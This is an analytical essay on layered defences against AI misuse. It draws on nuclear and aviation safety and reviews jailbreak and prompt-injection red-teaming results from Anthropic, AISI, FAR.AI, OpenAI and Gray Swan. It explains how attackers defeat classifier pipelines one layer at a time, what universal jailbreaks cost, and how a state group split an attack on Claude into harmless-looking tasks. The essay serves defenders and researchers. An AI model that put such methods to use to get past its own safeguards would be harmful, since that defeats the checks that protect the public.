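Low demand is the hardest condition to meet for AI. A nuclear weapon earns its owner no money and may bring sanctions or an attack, so most governments have been willing to go without. Almost any company can profit from a better AI model, and most buyers want it for ordinary work. A government that restricts one supplier therefore leaves thousands of legitimate customers looking for a replacement, and gives rival developers a reason to build one that attackers can also use.

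## Layered defences: when several barriers are stronger than one

Every safeguard described so far can fail or be bypassed, so people who protect dangerous things rarely rely on only one. They use several, so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. This approach, called *defence in depth*, comes from military strategy, and the nuclear power industry turned it into an engineering method.

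### What counts as a layer

Nuclear engineers began by putting physical barriers between radioactive material and the public. A typical reactor has four: the solid fuel, the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. But these barriers need protection. If the cooling stops, for example, the tubes can melt. Engineers therefore added equipment and procedures to keep the barriers intact and to limit the harm if they broke.

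The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set out five levels of defence in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996).

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prevent abnormal operation and failures | cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | control abnormal operation and detect failures | control and protection systems, surveillance |
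| 3 | control the accidents that designers planned for | built-in safety systems, accident procedures |
| 4 | control severe accidents and limit their consequences | extra equipment, accident management |
| 5 | limit the harm from a release of radioactive material | emergency response outside the plant |

Each level takes over when the one before it fails. Early versions had only three levels, and accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 drew attention to what people can still do after the safety systems have failed. INSAG considers it essential that the levels are independent, so that whatever disables one leaves the next working. It also says that operators may not keep running a plant with one element missing just because the others are still there.

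The psychologist James Reason developed the best-known model of layered defences, the *Swiss cheese model*, in work that began around 1990. He studied accidents in organisations, and his layers include management decisions, training and maintenance as well as equipment. Every layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Many of these weaknesses exist long before anything goes wrong, like the camera at Y-12 that had been broken for six months.

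In computer security, a layer is usually a control that an intruder has to get past, such as a firewall, a password or encryption. AI developers use the term in much the same way for refusal training and classifiers. *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017) dates the arrival of layered defence in nuclear safety to the 1960s and early 1970s, although some AI developers think the idea started in computer security.

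The meaning of "layer" has therefore narrowed. The five nuclear levels do different jobs, and the last one deals with harm that the others have failed to prevent, whereas three filters in a row all do the same job. According to *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, fences and doors are not independent layers either, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder and all need somebody to respond, as the three fences at Y-12 did.

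### The arithmetic of independent layers

If three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. Three mediocre layers together do as well as a single layer that is a hundred times better than any of them.

Aircraft makers depend on this multiplication. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that US regulators want each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test for it directly. But if an element and its independent backup each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail in that period is 1 in 100 million. Engineers can therefore claim a level of reliability they could never observe in a laboratory.

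False positives accumulate as well. If three filters each wrongly block 2 per cent of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent, together they block 5.9 per cent.

Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. Otherwise, the second number has to be the share of attacks that the second layer misses among those that got past the first, and the third number has to be the share that the third layer misses among those that got past both. For example, each of three layers might miss 10 per cent of attacks when tested separately. If the second layer misses half of the attacks that got past the first, and the third misses 80 per cent of those that got past both, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4 per cent, of attacks get past all three.

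### Common-cause failure

In June 1982 all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean. If each engine failed independently on one flight in 10,000, all four would fail together once in 10 million billion flights. The industry thought this so unlikely that pilots learned to treat signs of a four-engine failure as evidence of a faulty instrument. The aircraft had flown into volcanic ash, which clogged all the engines, and they restarted only after the plane had descended out of the cloud.

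This was a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Downer describes two others. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and fluid. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software produced a number too large to handle. An identical backup made the same calculation and shut down too, and the rocket broke up.

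Yellman (2006) distinguishes failures that cause other failures, like the engine explosion, from external events that affect several parts, like the ash. Designers can often reduce the risk from an explosion by moving the parts further apart, but this doesn't protect engines from ash, because every engine on an aircraft flies through the same air.

Engineers often estimate such failures with the *beta-factor model*, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975 for nuclear safety systems. Each layer fails with probability Q. A fraction β of its failures have a shared cause that disables all the layers at once, and the rest are independent. With three layers, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

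βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

Suppose each of three layers has a 10 per cent chance of failing (Q), and 10 per cent of those failures (β) have a shared cause that defeats all three layers. The chance that all three fail is then 0.01 + 0.09³, or 1.07 per cent, more than ten times the 0.1 per cent for independent layers.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
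| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.01% | 5.0% |

The probability that every layer fails can never fall below βQ, however many layers are added. Here Q is the probability that a single layer fails, and β is the share of those failures whose cause disables every layer at once. When β is 10 per cent, a fourth layer achieves almost nothing, while halving β would nearly halve the risk. The model is crude, because a real shared cause may disable two layers and leave the third working. Estimating β also requires records of past failures, which exist for pumps and generators but hardly at all for AI filters.

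### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Ariane's backup computer failed because it ran the same software as the main one. One remedy is to have different people write separate versions of the program, run them all and accept the majority's answer. Many engineers assumed that such versions would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported the first rigorous test of this assumption.

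Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of another version they had already tested heavily.

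Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1 per cent of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. In fact, two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap this large, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

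The students made similar mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at different universities shared them. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of the shared mistakes.

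The factor of ten may not apply elsewhere, because the programs all solved the same problem and had at most about a thousand lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson claimed only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the multiplication predicts, not that they are useless.

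Interest in the method has revived because AI models can now write many versions of a program cheaply, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If people at separate universities make the same mistakes, versions written by one AI model may well have even more mistakes in common. An AI developer's input filter, output filter and the model they protect may likewise share weaknesses if all three are built from similar training data.

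### Attackers who take one layer at a time

Unlike ash clouds and rounding errors, attackers look for weak layers. They also differ in skill, which is enough to make multiplying the layers' failure rates misleading. If nine attackers in ten are amateurs with a 2 per cent chance of getting past any one layer, and the tenth is an expert with an 82 per cent chance, each layer alone would still miss 10 per cent of attackers on average. But the first layer would stop most of the amateurs, so the other two would mainly face experts, and 55 per cent of the experts would get past all three. That is 5.5 per cent of all attackers, rather than the 0.1 per cent found by multiplying the averages.

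An attacker who can tell which layer stopped him has a further advantage. In an AI service with several filters, each new wording might have a 1 in 100 chance of getting past any particular filter. If the attacker learns only whether the whole attempt worked, he has to get past all the filters at once, so each added filter multiplies the number of attempts by 100. If he learns which filter blocked him, he can find wording that gets past the first one, keep it, and start on the next, so each filter adds only about 100 attempts. At ten cents an attempt, getting past three filters would cost him an average of about $100,000 in the first case and $30 in the second.

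| Filters | He sees only the overall result | He sees which filter blocked him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 attempts, $10 | 100 attempts, $10 |
| 2 | 10,000 attempts, $1,000 | 200 attempts, $20 |
| 3 | 1 million attempts, $100,000 | 300 attempts, $30 |
| 4 | 100 million attempts, $10 million | 400 attempts, $40 |

Adding a fourth filter may raise an attacker's cost by only ten dollars, rather than the hundredfold the defender hopes for, if the attacker can defeat each filter separately. A combination lock with three dials of 100 numbers has the same weakness. It has a million combinations, but a thief who can feel when each dial is in the right place needs at most 300 trials.

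These figures hold only if the pieces still work when the attacker combines them. In practice the pieces may interfere with each other, so attacking several layers together is likely to take somewhat more effort than the total for attacking each one separately.

Monitoring can restore much of the multiplied protection that several barriers provide. Suppose the service has three filters, and each blocked attempt carries a 1 per cent chance that the developer notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker has about an even chance of getting past each filter before being shut out, and so about a one in eight chance of getting past all three. If the developer notices 5 per cent of blocked attempts, the chance of getting past all three falls below 1 per cent, unless the attacker can return under new names.

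### A test of a layered AI pipeline

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested whether an attacker could do this to the safeguards on an AI model. Most of the team worked at FAR.AI, and the others were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the research. Several leading developers had begun using layered safeguards or promised to, but outsiders could not examine the individual layers of those systems, so the team built its own system from open-weight models.

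The defence had three layers. A classifier checked each request, the model could refuse to answer, and another classifier checked the answer. The team tried several classifiers made for this purpose, including Google's ShieldGemma. To their surprise, they got better results by giving instructions and a few examples to Gemma 2, the ordinary model from which ShieldGemma was fine-tuned.

Tests of the system used ClearHarm, a set of requests that have no legitimate use and whose answers could help someone cause severe harm. An attack counted as a success only if the answer got the highest harmfulness score.

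| Attack | Success rate on ClearHarm |
|---|---|
| Best ordinary attack, which rewords requests persuasively | 0% |
| Attack aimed at each layer in turn | 71% |
| Attack prepared on a different pipeline and then transferred | 33% |

In the staged attack, the team found a way past each layer separately, then combined these methods. They assumed that the attacker could see which layer had blocked a request, which some commercial services revealed at the time. For the transferred attack, they used a similar system, which they controlled completely, to prepare the parts that fool the classifiers.

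The staged attack took 507 hours of processing on H100 chips, and the transferred one took 15. At $4 an hour, the processing cost about $2,000 and $60 respectively. A skilled individual on RAND's scale could afford either, though these figures exclude the researchers' time and expertise.

The conditions favoured the defenders in one respect, because the team let the system refuse 15 per cent of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could. But commercial developers have larger models and can train their classifiers on much more data. Many of them check an answer while the model is still writing it, which McKenzie and colleagues say would have stopped their transferred attack. This kind of checking might also let the beginning of a harmful answer through before the filter reacts. The 33 per cent figure may somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the team saved time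 by testing candidates on the target's individual filters to choose the best ones. They think an attacker could make the same choice by trying combinations against the whole system.

The experiment shows that a determined attacker can defeat such a pipeline in stages. It didn't measure how much more effort each extra layer requires, so it supports the additive calculation only in outline. The layers still gave some protection. The staged attack did worse than the best ordinary attack had done against the model without any classifiers, because the parts that fooled the filters sometimes made the answer worse.

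McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to hide which layer blocked a request. Refusals should look alike and take equally long, which may mean running every check even after one has blocked the request. This uses more computing power, and legitimate users won't learn why the service turned them away. Anthropic's notices to blocked users of Claude Fable 5 help programmers but also attackers.

The other advice is aimed at attackers who practise on similar classifiers before attacking the real one. Developers should not release their classifiers or closely related ones, and should train them on private data so that they differ from anything an attacker can download. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues add that developers should test the whole system with attacks designed to get past several layers.

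### When more guards give less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less safe.

Adding a barrier can introduce a fault that defeats all the others. A second engine lets an aircraft keep flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Extra guards carry a similar risk, because any of them could be working for the attackers. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being a traitor, a force of five has a 4.9 per cent chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 has an 18 per cent chance.

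People may also shirk if they think somebody else will do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because engineers had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that each checked less carefully because so many others were also reviewing it, though he has no direct evidence.

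Sagan's remaining concern is overconfidence. People who believe a system is safer may take more risks with it, for example by postponing a repair because there is a backup. INSAG's ban on running a reactor with an element missing is meant to prevent this. Norman adds that conscientious employees defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work, by propping open locked doors or writing down passwords.

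In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that the conclusion depends on numbers nobody had measured. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn argued that a proportional reduction is more plausible. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job under each assumption.

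| Guards | Each loses 15 percentage points | Each loses 15 per cent | Each loses 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a sixth guard makes the whole force useless, which is hard to believe when so many sites employ far more. Bunn also thought that a larger force might be braver, since guards at some plants had said they would probably run from an attack they could not win. Such a force would also have enough people to apply a two-person rule, and one traitor among 20 guards would matter less than one among five.

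Neither Sagan nor Bunn had much evidence. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated Sagan's ideas and found that traitors could make extra guards counterproductive and that shirking made this worse. Overconfidence alone did not make extra guards counterproductive. A simulation built on those ideas can show only that they are consistent, not how strong the effects are at a real site. Sagan said in 2017, in a discussion published as CISAC's *Insider Threats*, that his exchange with Bunn had been rather theoretical and had shown how little good empirical work there was.

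### Layers that fail for different reasons

Sagan's argument is most convincing when the extra layer resembles the existing ones, such as another guard. It is weaker when each layer does a different job, because one fault is then less likely to defeat them all. The obvious safeguards against someone who wants an AI model's help with a biological weapon do different jobs.

| Layer | How an attacker gets past it | Does a new jailbreak help? |
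|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifiers | finds wording that works | yes |
| Monitoring of accounts over time | spreads requests out or uses many accounts | only if it also hides the requests |
| Identity checks on users | lies convincingly or borrows an identity | no |
| Screening of orders for DNA and other materials | deceives a supplier or finds a careless one | no |

If three classifiers each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests, and half of those misses are common to all three, together they let through about 5 per cent. Replacing two of them with an identity check that misses 20 per cent of impostors and a materials check that misses 30 per cent cuts this to 0.6 per cent (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3), if the three layers are independent. The combination lets through about one-eighth as many harmful requests, even though the new checks have two and three times the miss rate of the classifiers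 they replace.

These barriers would not be fully independent. A well-funded attacker such as a government has the money and skill to get past all of them, which makes it a common cause of failure. An insider may avoid both the classifiers and the identity check, and someone who steals the model's weights faces only the safeguards outside the developer's control, such as a DNA supplier's checks on orders.

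## How long the safeguards on AI models hold in tests

AI developers run some layers of defence themselves, mainly refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring. Companies, governments and independent researchers now regularly attack these layers to find out how long they hold. They call this *red-teaming*, an authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses.

Most of these tests look for a *universal jailbreak*, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a field such as biology. Someone building a weapon would have dozens of questions, so a trick that gets one forbidden answer would be of limited use. Testers report their results in hours, dollars or success rates, which mean little unless the reader knows who the attackers were, how much of the safeguards they could see and what they had to extract to succeed.

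### Anthropic's trials in early 2025

Anthropic ran two large trials of a pair of classifiers that check requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But this prototype of the classifiers refused far too many harmless requests for a commercial service.

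A revised version of the safeguard raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by about 24 per cent. In February 2025 Anthropic put a demonstration online for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one had found a true universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

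Those thousands of hours are a poor measure of how much work a skilled attacker needs to break the safeguards. Most of the participants probably had almost no chance of winning, so counting their hours inflates the total. The person who found the universal jailbreak can't have spent more than a week on the demonstration.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards with a small number of specialists, who work with the developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 counts a universal jailbreak as successful if it reliably extracts forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By that standard, AISI had broken the safeguards on every system it had tested.

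The time needed to bypass a model's safeguards varied widely. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert bypassed the safeguards on one model in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The other took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new attack. AISI thinks a novice would need far longer.

This is a 40-fold increase in effort, but it compares only two models. AISI doesn't name them or say whether the same company made both, so part of the increase may be a difference between developers rather than progress over time. Many attackers could also afford seven hours of expert work. At $200 an hour, the attack would cost about $1,400, and RAND's skilled individual has up to $10,000 to spend. But AISI measured whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have used the answers.

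AISI found that the strength of safeguards varied widely across models and types of request. Simple, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some recent models. The same model could be hard to jailbreak on biological weapons but easy on other subjects, and even within one subject it might answer some harmful requests without a jailbreak. Developers had put most of their effort into biology, where AISI thinks filtering may also be easier because fewer of the dangerous requests have legitimate uses.

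More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can be easier to attack, because it may understand a language or code that the weaker system monitoring it does not. AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into its defences. If that's right, a company can achieve the 40-fold difference by investing more in its defences.

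### The AI Security Leaderboard

AISI withheld the names of the models, so its results don't help anyone compare developers. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison that names the models it tested. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), assembles 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had picked.

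The attackers had no more access than a paying customer. Each attack was a fixed text, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and the software never adjusted it to the model's answers.

The team had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and hacking. To save money, it tested each combination on eight requests per field, then on 24 if at least half of those worked, and finally on all 72. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75 per cent) in one field.

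| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

An AI model graded the answers. When people checked 600 of its grades, it had counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes and 23.6 per cent of the successful ones as failures, so the true numbers of jailbreaks are probably higher. The graders looked for specific, usable instructions but did not check whether the science was right.

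The gap between developers also appeared in their previous models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 yielded no universal jailbreaks, while the expert's combinations found ten in biology on Grok 4.5's predecessor. On Grok 4.5 they found none in biology, but the model did no better than its predecessor in the other four fields. Finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that was universal in at least one field cost $58 on average. For hacking alone, the cost was $24. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field, which can't be right because no universal jailbreaks were found in biology.

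The ranking also doesn't penalize models for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would come first. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin, and OpenAI says the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, with some inconvenience to legitimate users. Part of the lead may therefore come from stricter thresholds rather than better classifiers.

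### What the $14,000 means

When an attacker tries combinations at random, the average cost of finding a jailbreak is roughly

c ÷ u

where c is the cost of testing one combination and u is the share of combinations that work. For Grok 4.5, u is 63 in 1,000, or about one in 16, so a cost of $58 implies just under $4 per combination. (FAR.AI's own calculation is more elaborate and allows for jailbreaks that are near-duplicates.)

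FAR.AI found no working combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could only set an upper limit on u. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 330 would work. An attacker would then have to test at least 330 on average. If FAR.AI had tested 10,000 combinations and found nothing, that minimum would have been ten times higher with the same safeguards. The $14,000 figure therefore depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tested as well as on how strong the safeguards are. The true cost could be far higher, and there may be no working combination.

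This cost is a minimum only for someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's software. A better method could be cheaper, since the expert's choices worked 12 times as often as random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and these attacks tend to work best against strong defences. An attacker without the software would have to write it first, so they would probably pay more.

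The $58 figure is also not a market price, since nobody offered to sell a jailbreak for that amount, and a published jailbreak is free to copy. The figures are most useful for comparing models that faced the same attacks. They suggest that an attacker who can't get past Claude Fable 5's safeguards could switch to Grok 4.5 and bypass its safeguards for little money, though Grok's capabilities would limit what he gained.

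FAR.AI argues that developers with weaker safeguards could close the gap, because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of safeguards with ChatGPT Agent in July, so both had spent about a year improving them by the time of the tests.

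### Three tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found one in every round of its testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, includes the AISI results. Outside testers hired by OpenAI produced a third set of results for the same model.

| Testers | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four private red-teaming organisations | saw the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts | found weaknesses, which OpenAI says it fixed before launch |
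| AISI | saw the same, plus the exact wording of the safety policy | universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours |
| FAR.AI | saw only the model's replies | no universal jailbreak in 1,500 combinations |

The results are compatible because the tests differed. AISI's experts adapted their attacks and knew immediately which safeguard had stopped them and why, so they could defeat the layers one at a time. An outsider wouldn't have this information and would need longer. FAR.AI used fixed attacks and tested the model after OpenAI had worked on fixes for the jailbreaks that AISI reported. AISI still expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

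AISI's jailbreaks also worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worries more about such jailbreaks than about ones that work on a single request, because a serious attack on a computer network takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that the attacker's costs rise exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak.

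That is true only if one refusal ends the attack. If each exchange has a 90 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of completing 100 in a row is about 1 in 38,000. But an attacker who can reword a blocked request and carry on needs only about 111 attempts for the whole task. So the safeguard depends on OpenAI closing or restricting the account after a few refusals. Even that would not stop an attacker with a universal jailbreak that rarely triggers a refusal.

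OpenAI's figures also show weaker protection in cybersecurity than in biology. In tests on deliberately difficult conversations, its monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous ones in biology and 80.6 per cent in cybersecurity. The tests don't measure detection rates in ordinary traffic, but the gap fits AISI's finding that developers' safeguards are strongest in biology.

### Automated search

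OpenAI also used software to search for jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At $1.50 an hour, this would cost about $1 million, which is the whole budget of a criminal group on RAND's scale.

OpenAI tested the best attack from the search on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak hardly impaired the model. With blocking switched on, the model solved 10 per cent using the jailbreak. This fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but that result applies only to this attack, and OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model.

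OpenAI repeated the exercise for its next flagship model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that old jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks in its tests, but that new searches found other jailbreaks that got the model to help develop such attacks. OpenAI has put measures in place against the new jailbreaks too. One part of the search took about 200,000 hours of processing for the model being tested, not counting the models used to attack it.

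In another set of tests, OpenAI measured how often its models' training led them to refuse hacking requests that came with a jailbreak. Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference probably overstates the progress, because OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written specifically to beat its earlier models, which were therefore bound to do badly. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

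Developers can use automated search to make jailbreaks more expensive for attackers if they search first and fix what they find. These fixes reduce u, the share of attacks that work, in the formula above. If Grok's developer blocked nine-tenths of the working combinations of techniques, the average cost of finding a working one at random would rise from $58 to $580. This might take only a few fixes, because the combinations share techniques and blocking one technique can disable hundreds of combinations.

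The same software reduces the attacker's labour. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Cheaper computing also reduces c, the cost of each attempt.

When searching for jailbreaks, the developer can examine the model's internal workings, read the monitor's reasoning, and make as many attempts as its resources allow, while an outsider may attract attention by sending thousands of requests that get blocked. But the developer has to search again for every new model and every change to the safeguards, and it has to find the jailbreaks that matter before anyone else does.

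### Prompt injection is a different test

Newspapers and developers often report results for jailbreaks and prompt injection together, but the two kinds of test measure protection against different people. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, so a developer can do well on one test and badly on the other.

Astra also resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor. Against OpenAI's own automated attacker, it resisted 99.79 per cent of hidden instructions, compared with 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent.

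Gray Swan tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions earlier in 2026. An attack succeeded if it got the agent to do something harmful, such as stealing data or making an unauthorised payment. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed an estimated 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27.0 per cent against Sol. Schneier quoted 20 per cent for Sol with the same number of attempts, so the figure presumably depends heavily on which attacks the testers include. The attacks also predate Astra's release, and an attacker who could study Astra might do better.

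Google's Gemini 4 Argon did even better in Gray Swan's later tests, but we can't tell from those results whether Google has fixed the vulnerabilities to misuse that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Prompt injection can also be dangerous in combination with other flaws, even when its measured success rate is low. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two conventional software flaws and at first thought other security measures made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a prompt injection in an attack that worked about half the time. This could have let an attacker remotely control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

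### Attackers with more money than the testers

None of these tests used close to the resources a state could spend. The largest with a published size, OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about $1 million. On RAND's scale, a standard state operation has ten times that budget and a top-priority one has a thousand times. A state could also bribe an employee for the kind of inside information that AISI had, or steal the weights and run the model without most of its safeguards. The tests are good evidence that the best safeguards now stop amateurs and delay skilled individuals, but they provide no evidence that any safeguard would stop a state.

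A successful jailbreak is also becoming more useful to attackers. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building as its hardest hacking test. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it was able to finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the test measured what an attacker could gain from a successful jailbreak, not how hard it is to find one.

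A successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, so the jailbreak would be the main expense, and the attacker would have to pay for it only once. If a jailbreak cost $14,000 to find and kept working, an attacker who used it on 100 similar networks would spend an average of $308 per network.

Real networks would probably be harder to break into than the simulated one, which had no security staff watching for intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the median run lasted about 15 hours, and the developer of a hosted model would have that long to notice the attack and close the account.

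## Detecting and repairing a breach

Fifteen hours is enough time for a developer to close an attacker's account, if somebody is watching. But the jailbreak still works for anyone else who has it, so the developer also has to repair the safeguard. Software companies have been fixing security flaws for decades, and they usually follow the same steps.

1. Someone finds a flaw. It may be an employee, an outside researcher or an attacker.
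2. The finder reports it to the company or exploits it. If the finder exploits it, the company has to detect the attack.
3. The company ranks the flaw by severity, because it usually has more reports than engineers.
4. Engineers write a patch, which is a change that removes or blocks the flaw.
5. Testers check that the patch stops the original attack, that a slightly different attack doesn't get through, and that legitimate users can still work.
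6. Customers install the patch.

A flaw's *window of exposure* starts when the first attacker knows how to exploit it and ends when the target installs the patch. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the NSA had secretly been exploiting, reportedly for more than five years. In April an anonymous group published the NSA's attack tool, and in May criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers. The patch had been available for 59 days, but it protected only the computers whose owners had installed it.

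Suppose a company takes 20 days to notice an attack, 2 to rank the flaw, 5 to write a patch and 3 to test it, and customers take another 60 days to install it. Attackers then have a window of 90 days in which to use the flaw. The developer of a hosted AI model runs the model itself and doesn't have to wait for customers to install the patch, so its window is 30 days. Halving the time it takes to write the patch would save 2.5 days, while halving the time it takes to notice the attack would save 10. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the window may never close, because nobody has to install the patch.

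### Catching the attacker

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. By then the group had broken into a small number of its targets.

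How much a ban achieves depends on how easily the attacker can open another account. Suppose an attack takes 200 suspicious requests, the company bans each account after ten, and a new account costs $20. The attacker needs 20 accounts, which cost $400. If the company also checks identities and a convincing fake costs $500, the attacker needs $10,000 worth of fakes for the same attack.

Investigators also need records to find related accounts and work out how an attack got through. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. It acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has "real costs" with customers, some of whom presumably don't want anyone to store their confidential work.

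### Whether patching uses up the flaws

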